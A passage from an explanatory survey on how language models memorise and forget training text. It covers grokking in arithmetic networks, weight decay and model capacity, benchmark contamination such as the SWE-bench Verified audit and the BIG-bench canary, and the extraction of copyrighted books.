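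However, experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that one exposure is rarely enough to make a string extractable. If a string needs 20 exposures, the full run must contain about 330 copies for 20 to appear in the first 6%. Common licences may easily have that many. For less common strings, near copies or general predictability probably explain much of the model's success at exact completion.

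The calculation also assumes that the copies are in random order. Bordt and Pawelczyk say that Ai2 shuffled the data for OLMo 2 before training, but Leybzon and Kervadec could not establish the order for the first OLMo, the model with the 6% figure. The model is less likely to have trained on any of the copies early if they tend to be close together, for instance because one document repeats a notice several times, and more likely if common text comes first.

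Pythia allows a more direct test because its training order is public. A researcher could take the check that the Stanford AI Lab ran on its passage of medical abbreviations and repeat it on thousands of strings. This would show how many early completions depend on an exact copy. The results could also help explain why Pythia's loss on memorised strings falls below its loss on the controls so early in training.

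A model that can complete a string at every checkpoint may therefore not have retained it from a single training step. Each new near copy can renew the model's ability to complete the string, so a template that is common throughout the data will look like a very durable memory. The deletion experiments suggest that many extractable strings could be renewed in this way.

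## Does a model drop its copies once it learns the rule?

Near copies or a general rule can give a model a second way to produce a string it has stored. On one common account, a model that finds the rule then drops the copy. Training would start with memorisation and end with generalisation, and any strings the finished model could still reproduce would be left over from the earlier stage. This happens in small networks that learn arithmetic. Researchers know both the rule and the full list of answers in these tasks, so they can work out whether a network is using the rule or stored answers.

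### Generalising long after memorising

In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on half of all the division problems modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network got almost all the training problems right within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of solving the others until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get those right too. The researchers named this late generalisation grokking.

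The length of the delay depends on the set-up. When Power and colleagues used more of the problems for training, accuracy on the training and held-out problems rose more closely together. For one operation, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network never generalised in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. A network may therefore fail to find a simple rule that exists. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking in image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it in arithmetic. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, they did this by controlling the size of the weights at the start of training.

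Late generalisation alone doesn't show that a network has dropped its stored answers. The network still gets the training problems right, and it could be using those answers, the rule or both.

### How the rule replaces the table

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) answered this question for addition modulo 113 by working out which rule their network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on about 3,831 (30%) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums.

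The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. If one full turn represents 113, then 100 is at 319° and 50 is at 159°. Together they make 478°, which is one full turn plus 118°, the position of 37. This is the right answer, because 150 − 113 = 37. The network does this with five circles at once, on which the numbers advance at different speeds. Its score for each possible answer $c$ to the sum $a+b$ is approximately

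$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right),$$

where $k$ takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight given to each circle. When $c$ is the right answer, all five cosines equal 1. For any other answer, they partly cancel.

Knowing the rule, the researchers could remove these five waves from the output and see how well the network did on its training sums without them. They could also keep only the waves and see how well the rule did alone. They did this throughout training and found three phases:

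- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** The loss on the training sums fell even without the waves, so the network was not yet using the rule.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** The ordinary training loss stayed flat, but the loss without the waves rose. The network was relying more and more on the rule, although it still failed on new sums.
- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The sum of the squared weights dropped sharply, and the network suddenly began to get new sums right.

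The network had therefore built most of the rule well before its test scores improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the same partly overlapping phases in networks that learn other mathematical operations. According to the paper, a network needs the general solution without the memorised one to succeed on new problems, so the jump comes during cleanup. In the finished addition network, removing everything except the five waves lowered the loss by 70%, so whatever remained of the table was no longer helping.

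Weight decay explains the cleanup. Training with it roughly minimises the loss plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the right answer must score 9 higher than the others, and the signal for it passes through two weights, which multiply. The smallest sum of squares that gives 9 comes from 3 × 3, which adds 9 + 9 = 18. In a table with its own two weights for each of the 3,831 training sums, the squares would then total about 69,000. If the rule needs the equivalent of 1,000 such paths to cover every sum, its squares would total 18,000.

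If the rule supplies 3 of the 9 and the table supplies the other 6, the network's answers and loss stay the same, but the total cost falls from 69,000 to about 52,000. Each further shift from the table to the rule lowers the cost, until the table supplies nothing.

With fewer examples, the table becomes more efficient than the rule. A table for only 500 sums would come to 9,000, half the figure for the rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits Varma and colleagues (2023) with explaining grokking by this difference in efficiency. They correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule loses it again after further training on a much smaller dataset. Weight decay therefore favours whichever solution is more efficient, which on a small enough dataset is the table.

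Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting), but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. The noise from training on small batches may have had a similar effect. The researchers measured only the network's loss and accuracy in that run, so the network may also have learned the rule and kept its table.

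### What no rule can replace

We can count in bits how much a model saves by learning one rule that produces the whole addition table instead of storing each answer. Specifying one of 113 equally likely answers takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits, so storing the full table takes about 87,000 bits, and storing the part used for training takes about 26,000.

A model that has learned how people write contact details can predict the words around a telephone number in a training document and where the digits begin and end. But if the seven digits are random, its chance of guessing them all is one in 10 million, however well it generalises. To reproduce the number reliably, it has to store the digits, which take $7 \times \log_2 10 \approx 23$ bits.

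Most text lies between these two cases. Grammar and common phrases predict part of a sentence, and the model has to store the rest. Suppose general language skill leaves 4 bits of uncertainty per token in a 32-token string, and further training reduces this to 3. The amount left to store falls from 128 bits to 96, so better general skill can reduce what the model must store for an exact copy without removing the need to store anything.

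Language models lose many rare strings, but this doesn't show that a rule has replaced them. The random canaries described earlier faded too, and no rule could have replaced those. Weight decay and later updates can erase a string whether or not the model has another way to produce it.

The training conditions also differ. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, weight decay shrank each weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight changed only by decay would fall to less than a millionth of its value by the end of the cleanup. With the typical language model settings used earlier, it would still have about 5% of its value after 100,000 steps. But the arithmetic network trained on every example at every step, so each step could restore any stored answer the network still needed, whereas a language model may train on a rare string only once.

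### Rules with exceptions

Researchers can add wrong answers to an arithmetic table to test whether a network keeps arbitrary items after learning the rule. The rule can't produce these answers, so a network that gives them must have memorised them.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained a two-layer network on half of the sums modulo 97, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. The training set therefore had about 1,650 corrupted answers and about 3,050 correct ones. The outcome depended on the weight decay setting.

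| Weight decay | Corrupted training answers | Sums outside the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Network memorises nearly all | Nearly all correct |
| 5 | Network memorises some and gives the true answer for others | Nearly all correct |
| 15 | Network memorises almost none and gives the true answers instead | Nearly all correct |
| 20 | Network ends up guessing | Network learns the rule, then loses it |

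Without weight decay, the network kept both the rule and the corrupted answers, largely in separate neurons. The neurons that carried the rule had weights with a regular wave pattern. When the researchers removed the neurons with the least regular weights first, the network lost the corrupted answers but still got new sums right. When they removed those with the most regular weights first, it lost the rule but kept the corrupted answers.

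With enough regularisation, the network learned both the rule and the exceptions, then lost the exceptions. Its training accuracy fell suddenly from 100% to about 65%, the share of training examples that had correct answers. So the network did drop its copies after learning a rule, but the rule did not replace them, because the network could no longer give the answers it had memorised. Each exception needs its own weights, which lower the loss on only one example. The rule lowers the loss on thousands, so strong weight decay removes the exceptions first.

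With a setting of 15 and a learning rate of 0.01, that weight decay shrank each weight by 15% per step, about 5,000 times the rate in the earlier language model example. The experiment shows that enough weight decay can remove arbitrary items, but it gives no reason to expect the same at ordinary settings.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, ran a similar test with a four-layer transformer trained on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers. They gave 2,000 of the sums (5%) an answer in which every digit was wrong. For example, 3012 + 2473 might be given as 7143 instead of 5485. They focused on the first digit of the answer because a network that gets it right can usually complete the rest.

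The network learned the rule first. By step 4,000, it gave the true first digit for almost all the corrupted sums, although it had never trained on their true answers. It began to memorise the wrong answers only after step 5,000. By the end, it gave nearly all the wrong answers it had trained on and still got almost all new sums right. This reverses the order in grokking, and Du and colleagues don't claim that either order is universal. Eichin and colleagues found that Pythia memorises strings while it is still learning basic grammar, so it doesn't fit either order neatly.

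The memorised answers also seemed to depend on the rule. The researchers checked which answer the network would give if each layer were the last. At an intermediate layer, this answer matched the true digit for about 50% of the corrupted sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. At the final layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The network apparently still worked towards the correct sum and then changed the result.

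For one corrupted sum, 3536 + 4028, the network was trained to answer 6108 instead of the correct 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this had an activity of 2.07 before the network memorised the wrong answer and 0.18 afterwards. Its response to most other sums hardly changed. When the researchers restored the neurons' earlier activity, recall of the wrong answers dropped sharply, but the network still got new sums right.

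They found further evidence in a task with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To work out the answer, a network has to identify the mentor first, but it could recall a memorised wrong answer without doing so. Removing information about the mentor from its internal state still made the network considerably worse at recalling the wrong answers. If memory in language models works the same way, learning a rule may help a model store exceptions to it.

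Doshi and colleagues found mostly separate neurons for the rule and the exceptions, while Du and colleagues found shared ones, but they studied different networks and tasks. In each experiment, a network could keep both. These networks trained on the exceptions repeatedly, however, so the results don't show how long an exception would last once training on it stopped.

### Facts and their wording

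Most facts are also arbitrary, in that no rule predicts them, but a model can know a fact without remembering the sentence that stated it. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes a way to measure the two separately. The researchers inserted passages about invented people, places and things into a model's training batches and tracked the log-probability it gave to three kinds of text: the exact wording of the passage, a paraphrase of a single sentence, and text that required combining facts from several sentences. The log-probabilities rose over several steps after the model trained on a passage, as recall did in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

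These measurements can show whether a model forgets wording faster than content, but that pattern wouldn't mean that a rule had replaced the copy. Suppose a passage states that an invented town elected its first mayor in 1874. A model that forgets the sentence but can still give the year has lost the predictable part, such as the word order, and kept the part it couldn't have worked out. A rule could replace the copy only if the model could derive the year from something else it had learned, which is impossible for an invented town.

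### When the data exceed the model's capacity

The best evidence for the account in ordinary text comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*. They divide what a model has learned into generalisation, which is information about text of that kind, and unintended memorisation, which is information about the particular dataset. To separate the two, they compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge. For a string $x$, their estimate in bits is

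$$\text{mem}_U(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\big(p_{\text{trained}}(x),\; p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

If the reference model gives a string a probability of $2^{-100}$ and the trained model gives it $2^{-80}$, the trained model has memorised an estimated 20 bits of the string. The estimate is zero if the trained model predicts the string no better than the reference model does.

"How Much Do Language Models Memorize?" first measured capacity with random tokens, which have no patterns to generalise. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so at 11 bits per token it contained 704 bits. As the number of strings grew, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the weights' numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

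With web text, unintended memorisation also rose until the dataset reached the model's capacity. Beyond that point, it fell and the models predicted new text better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each example separately has to share information between examples, which leads it to generalise. Models trained on large enough datasets reproduced training strings at almost exactly the same rate as unseen strings. The researchers conclude that generalisation explains all the successful extractions from those models.

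However, this compares different models, each trained on a dataset of a different size, rather than following one model as it stores strings and later drops them. The researchers had also removed duplicates from the text, whereas most of the strings that Pythia can reproduce occur many times in its training data.

The choice of reference model may exaggerate the fall. For text, the reference was a model trained on a larger collection that included the smaller model's training data, so the method can count a string that both models have memorised as general knowledge. For instance, if the smaller model gives a string a probability of $2^{-30}$ and the reference gives it $2^{-10}$, the estimated memorisation is zero, even if neither model could have predicted the string without training on it.

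Networks also do not always have to reach capacity before they generalise. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) applied the same idea of capacity to modular division. Their networks stored about 0.785 bits per weight, so memorising a training set of half the problems modulo 113 would take about 43,000 bits, or roughly 55,000 weights. Some networks with more than enough capacity to memorise those training problems still learned them and the held-out problems together, without a memorising stage first.

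According to Song and Ye, this depends on whether a network is faster at memorising answers or at learning the rule. They measured how long each size of network took to learn division and how long it took to memorise the same number of bits of random answers. Larger networks memorised faster. According to their fitted curve, memorising takes about 21 epochs if the data would fill 5% of a network's capacity and about 3,100 if the data would fill half of it. Consistent grokking began at roughly the size at which memorising became faster than learning the rule.

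More data also slows memorisation. Song and Ye predicted from their results for smaller tables that no size of network would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. At moduli of 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. A language model's training data far exceed its capacity, so if this result carries over to text, we shouldn't expect a separate memorising stage for common patterns such as grammar.

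A low average for unintended memorisation is also weak evidence of whether a model has stored a particular string. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store about 25 billion bits. That averages about 0.004 bits per token over the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main training stage. But 1% of that capacity could store more than ten million random seven-digit numbers.

Such strings could also go unnoticed when the extraction rates for training text and new text appear equal. Morris and colleagues estimated the rate for new text from 10,000 sequences. If the true rate was 1%, the standard error would be about 0.1 percentage points. A training set of a million sequences could then contain 1,000 additional stored strings without a clear difference between the two rates.

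For example, they trained one of their own models, which had 20 million weights, on more English web text than it could memorise. (They give the number of sequences as about 65,500 in one place and 260,000 in another.) A few sequences in other languages had slipped into the data, including one in Japanese that the model could reproduce in full from a single token. Of the 20 sequences it had memorised most strongly, 17 contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. Learning more about English would hardly help the model predict these sequences. Training on English text may also have disturbed its memory of them less, because English text rarely uses the same tokens.

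## When test questions survive in the model

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Developers report benchmark scores as evidence of what their models can do, but a model that has stored an answer can give it without the general skill the question is meant to test. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions often get into training data, a problem known as contamination.

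Suppose a model can work out the answers to half the questions in a benchmark, and 20% of the questions were in its training data. If it still remembers all of those answers, it gets that 20% right plus half of the remaining 80%, for a score of 60%. If it remembers only a quarter of them, it scores 52.5%. If it has forgotten them all, it scores 50%, the same as without contamination. Finding test questions in the training data therefore doesn't show whether they raised the score, or by how much.

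A gap in scores between contaminated and clean questions may not come from contamination alone. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) points out that the two groups may also differ in difficulty, format or popularity. The most reliable way to measure the effect of contamination is to choose questions at random and insert them into the training data.

### Inserting the questions

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models with GPT-3's design on educational web pages. They inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, with the correct answers, at random positions in this text. Some questions appeared 4 times, others 12, 36 or 144 times, and 10,000 never appeared. (The paper's tables give 32 instead of 36.) A model's answer to a question is the option to which it gives the highest probability.

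The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the amount that an earlier study of a model called Chinchilla recommended. Bordt and colleagues use this amount as their unit of training length.

| Weights | Not inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 or 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
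| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

The smallest model did better on questions it had trained on 12 times than the largest did on questions it had never seen. Anyone who compared only those two scores would wrongly conclude that the smallest model was more capable.

The extra correct answers came from memory of particular questions. A heavily contaminated model got more than 97% of its inserted questions right but only 42.2% of the held-out ones, almost the same as the 41.9% scored by a model trained without insertions. The researchers had removed near-duplicate questions before the experiment. Almost all of these were pairs from the same benchmark, but a few pairs came from different ones. For example, a question in one benchmark about why waves push a toy boat towards the shore has the same answer, energy, as a question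 in another about what a wave transfers.

Multiple-choice scores are sensitive to weak memories, because a slight rise in the probability of the right option can put it first. A model that has to write out a solution needs to remember much more. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models with 34 to 344 million weights on web text that included up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved hardly any more problems than uncontaminated ones, although even a single copy considerably lowered the loss on the test solutions. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies.

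### How long the advantage lasts

In the experiments with multiple-choice questions, longer training reduced the advantage. With 12 copies of each question spread over the run, the 124-million-weight model gained 18 percentage points in a run of about 5 billion tokens, but had no detectable gain in a run of about 37 billion. Wei and colleagues found a similar dilution with the texts they inserted, which included test questions.

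To see whether the model was forgetting, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies in one early period, then continued training on new text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, every group of inserted questions still had an advantage. After 12.5 billion, none did, even with 144 copies. In another run, later training repeated the same 100 million tokens, and the gap in loss between inserted and held-out questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero. New text therefore seems to matter for forgetting, which may explain why Tirumala and colleagues, who trained on one collection many times, found a stable baseline.

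Bordt and colleagues call the questions "completely forgotten" because the difference in accuracy was no longer statistically significant. But the 144-copy group had only 2,000 questions, so a significance test could easily miss a gain of one or two points.

Bordt and Pawelczyk later repeated the experiment with OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens. When the copies were spread over the run, four copies raised accuracy by about one point and 144 raised it by 19 points, less than half the gain in the earlier model of similar size. When they inserted the copies early, the effects of four and 144 copies were still statistically significant after training on five more Chinchilla units of text, but the effects of 12 and 36 were not. They suspect the groups of questions differed slightly to begin with, which might also account for part of the lasting effect of 144 copies.

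Larger models took longer to forget. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained OLMo model with 7 billion weights and trained it on four benchmarks, using four copies of each question. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 25,000 more training steps (about 110 billion tokens), it had lost 87% of that gain. Accuracy on two of the benchmarks was no longer significantly above its original level, and about 2 points of the gain remained on the other two. A model with about a sixth as many weights had a forgetting curve of the same shape but needed only about a sixth as many tokens. If this pattern continued up to 70 billion weights, losing 87% of the gain would take about 1.1 trillion tokens. Llama 3 70B was reportedly trained on 15 trillion, so it would have had time to forget all but the most recent questions. However, nobody has tested the pattern at that size.

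Questions that enter the data late are therefore more likely to inflate a score. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, found that deliberately adding whole test sets late in training had a substantial effect on final scores. The team thinks such heavy leakage is unlikely to happen by accident. But it also found that some filters for high-quality text increase the share of leaked test questions, and developers often save their best text for the end of training.

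### Estimating what is left from weight decay

Developers can't afford to repeat these experiments on their largest models, so Bordt and colleagues looked for an estimate that needs only the training settings. Weight decay gradually shrinks whatever earlier updates added to the weights. After $T$ steps, the weights are

$$\theta_T = w_0\,\theta_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\eta_t\,\hat g_t, \qquad w_t = \prod_{i=t+1}^{T} (1-\eta_i\lambda),$$

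where $\theta_0$ are the starting weights, $\hat g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ after Adam has rescaled it, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay setting. The factor $w_t$ is the share of the update from step $t$ that remains at the end. If $\bar\eta$ is the average learning rate after step $t$, this share is at most $\varepsilon$ once the number of later steps reaches

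$$\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\lambda\bar\eta}.$$

For example, in a hypothetical run of 500,000 steps, the learning rate falls linearly from 0.0003 to 0.00003. The starting value is the peak that *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) lists for the first 7-billion-weight OLMo. The run uses a $\lambda$ of 0.1, which *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes as the standard default.

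If the model trains on a test question at step 50,000, it has 450,000 steps left in the run. The learning rate averages 0.00015 over those steps, so the update from that question is certain to have shrunk to 1% or less of its original size after $4.61/(0.1 \times 0.00015)$, or about 307,000 steps. Multiplying out the factors for all the remaining steps gives about 0.1% at the end of the run. For a question at step 250,000, about 9% of the update remains at the end, and for one at step 450,000, about 80% remains.

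The model may still remember a question when only a small share of the update remains, because the update also affected the gradients of every later step. So Bordt and colleagues compared the formula with actual forgetting in the 124-million-weight model. At all four weight decay settings they tried, the advantage in loss on questions with 144 copies fell faster than the formula predicted. It also fell substantially with no weight decay, because later updates overwrite old ones. They treat the formula as a rough upper limit on what remains, and estimate that the 7-billion-weight OLMo has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

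These estimates are based on a comparison in one very small model. They also apply only to the update from one training step. People copy and discuss popular benchmark questions across the web, and each later copy in the training data produces a new update. Bordt and colleagues studied only exact copies of test questions, and warn that models may forget random strings or personal details at a different rate.

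### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known benchmarks of programming ability, partly because of contamination. The benchmark has 500 problems taken from 12 public Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a fault and the project's code from before the repair, and must write a fix that passes a set of hidden tests. Because the projects are public, the original repairs are too.

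OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that suspicion first arose when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the Django project had added this parameter around version 4.1. Remembering such details can directly raise a score, because a model could not work out the parameter's name through skill alone.

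OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 had each problem's description, tests and original repair, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much specific information each answer revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

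All three models reproduced details of some repairs or descriptions, but the published examples are not equally convincing:

- GPT-5.2 wrote the correct two-line repair after a hint that the program shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. The hint gives away most of the repair, although the model also included a check for a missing password.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code exactly. But the repair consisted of deleting them, so they had been in the project's public code beforehand. The model may have learned them from there without seeing the repair.
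- Gemini 3 Flash received only the problem's identification number, and supplied the fault, the names of the affected patterns and the corrected code. This is the strongest of the three examples, since the prompt contained almost nothing to work from.

These answers show that the models had trained on the projects or on pages about them. They don't show how much this raised the models' scores, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems had strong signs of contamination. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 suspicious problems from memory, they would account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

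Flaws in the benchmark also lowered scores. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name and so rejected correct repairs. On problems like these, a model that remembers the original repair has an advantage over one that can only program well.

OpenAI advised other developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and to use SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro were also broken. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

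Anthropic has tried to keep using the benchmark by checking individual answers for signs of memorisation. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a Claude model compared each repair with the original and estimated the probability that it came from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. This helps with short, obvious repairs, but a model could also remember which function to change and write the repair differently.

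### The BIG-bench canary

The makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests released in 2022, tried to keep their questions out of training data. They put the same unique string of hexadecimal digits in the test files so that developers could delete any document containing it. This string is also called a canary but, unlike the canaries used to measure exposure, it is meant to stay out of the training data. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that the method works only if developers know about the string and choose to filter out documents that contain it.

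*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists five models that can reproduce the canary string: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another tester obtained it from Llama 3.1 405B. No general rule could produce this sequence of digits, so these models must have trained on text that contained it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes from this that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

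That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the string also appears outside the test files. Makers of other benchmarks have included it in their own canaries, and *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* mentions blog posts that contain it. The same post reports that Google removes text containing benchmark questions rather than documents containing the canary. A model trained on such data could have learned the canary without being trained on the questions. The post argues that this filter is weaker, since it may miss benchmarks that Google didn't think of. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replies that it is stronger, since it also catches questions copied without the canary.

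Even if the test files were in the training data, the canary would be much easier to retain than the questions. Suppose 1,000 documents each contain the canary and one question that appears nowhere else. The model trains on the canary 1,000 times and on each question once. The experiments with inserted questions suggest that it could retain the canary for the whole run and lose nearly all the questions.

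Testing directly whether a model can recall the benchmark's files gives better evidence. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a finding that GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 not trained as an assistant, recalled large portions of the code for some of 19 tasks. So some of the benchmark's text had survived in that model, but the finding doesn't show whether this raised its scores.

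### Altered and newly written questions

Anyone with access to a model can compare its score on the original questions with its score on altered versions. Schaeffer and colleagues gave their contaminated models two altered versions of the MATH problems. One reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and the other kept the wording but changed the numbers and therefore the answers. They report scores of at most 0.04% on each version, or two problems in 5,000, even with hundreds of copies of the originals in the training data, so the models had learned nothing they could use on a slightly different problem.

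The result is so clear partly because the models were tiny and could solve almost nothing without relying on memory. Larger models can connect a reworded question with the original. *Catch me if you can!* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 13 billion weights that was trained on paraphrases and translations of test questions. It scored about as well as GPT-4 on three benchmarks, and a standard check for contamination found nothing.

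Singh measured how far memory of answers carries over to altered questions. He wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible values, and chose the correct value arbitrarily so that nothing in the task revealed it. He then trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a finished model), each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. This let him compare, for every task, an adapter trained on its answer with one that wasn't.

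Without training on the answer, accuracy was about 25%, the same as guessing. Training on it raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and programming language. When Singh paraphrased the tasks, the gain was almost unchanged, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. When he changed the names and structure of the data but kept the correct value, the gain was still 2.8 to 5.6 points. The size of these gains depends on his training settings, and they provide little evidence about ordinary benchmarks, where a model can work out many answers. But they show that a model can pass a paraphrase test from memory if the stored answer is still correct.

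Changing the numbers in a question prevents a model from answering correctly from memory, because the stored answer becomes wrong. This method works only for questions such as sums, where new numbers produce a new question of known difficulty with a different answer. A question about who wrote a novel has nothing similar to change.

Newly written questions avoid the problem if they appear after the model's training data ends. *A Natural Experiment on LLM Data Contamination in Code Generation* compares GPT models' results on programming problems published before and after their training cutoffs. More recently, the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad opened on 21 March, after Claude Opus 4.8's training data ended. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report, gives the model's score as 96.7, compared with 69.3 for the previous model. Memory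 of those exam problems can't explain the score. The model may have trained on older problems with similar solutions, but applying a known method to a new problem is part of the skill the exam tests.

Similar questions are a bigger concern when developers train on material that closely follows a benchmark's format. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3 and other models on reworded test questions. Scores rose on those test questions and on others from the same benchmark that had no reworded versions in the training data, but not on related benchmarks. A tester who gave such a model new questions in the same style would see no drop in scores, and might wrongly conclude that the model had a broad skill.

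A drop on altered questions can have causes other than memory. Suppose a model gets 80% of the original questions right and 70% of the altered ones. If a second model that finished training before the benchmark existed scores 60% and 56%, the altered questions are probably harder, which could explain about 4 points of the first model's 10-point drop. The other 6 points are a better estimate of what memory contributes, if the extra difficulty affects both models equally. The first model may also be more easily confused by unusual wording. It still gets 70% of the altered questions right, so most of its score doesn't depend on having stored the exact originals.

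When a model scores lower on altered test questions, its wrong answers can help identify the cause. If a new number changes the correct answer from 42 to 57 and the model still answers 42, it has probably remembered the original. If it makes an ordinary arithmetic mistake, the drop is more likely to come from harder numbers or weak calculation.

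## The claim that models learn patterns and not copies

Companies that build language models often say that a model learns patterns from its training text and does not keep copies of it. That statement combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- A model cannot reproduce most of its training text.
- A model stores none of its training text.
- A model's useful abilities come from general patterns.

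Low reproduction rates support only the claim that a model has not stored most of its training text, since a model could store every word of a few hundred books and reproduce almost nothing else it trained on. Good results on new problems are evidence of general skill, but a model can have that skill and also store passages. Similarly, the arithmetic networks learned the rule and still kept the wrong answers from their training data.

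### Most text, and a few whole books

There is strong evidence that a model cannot reproduce most of its training text. The final OLMo checkpoint, for example, reproduced only 2.19% of the strings in Leybzon and Kervadec's test. Models also have limited capacity. Morris and colleagues' estimate, which comes from small models, implies that a model with 7 billion weights has room for about 8 billion tokens if each needs 3 bits beyond what general language skill predicts. That is 0.14% of the tokens in Olmo 3's main training stage. The stored text could account for a larger share of the data, since repeated text needs to be stored only once, but the same weights also have to hold everything else the model has learned.

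The same arithmetic doesn't rule out a model storing a particular book. *The Great Gatsby* has about 270,000 characters, or perhaps 68,000 tokens, so storing it would take around 200,000 bits. That is less than a millionth of the capacity of a model with 70 billion weights, if the estimate holds at that size.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of individual books a model can reproduce. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that the developers of Llama and Pythia used for training. They picked 100 at random and chose the other 100 by hand, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by writers who were suing Meta. The results therefore show how much memorisation varies between books, but not what share of all books a model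 has memorised.

For each book, they took a passage of 100 tokens, moved 10 characters forward, took another, and continued to the end. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. They used the first 50 tokens of each passage as a prompt and calculated the probability $p_z$ that the model would produce the next 50 exactly, sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each position. They counted a passage $z$ as extracted if $p_z$ was at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 attempts. The coverage of a book is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one continuation with a probability of $\tau$ or more:

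$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{L}\left|\bigcup_{z:\,p_z \ge \tau} \text{span}(z)\right|,$$

where $L$ is the length of the book in characters and $\text{span}(z)$ is the set of characters in the continuation of passage $z$. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers suing Meta.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
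|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
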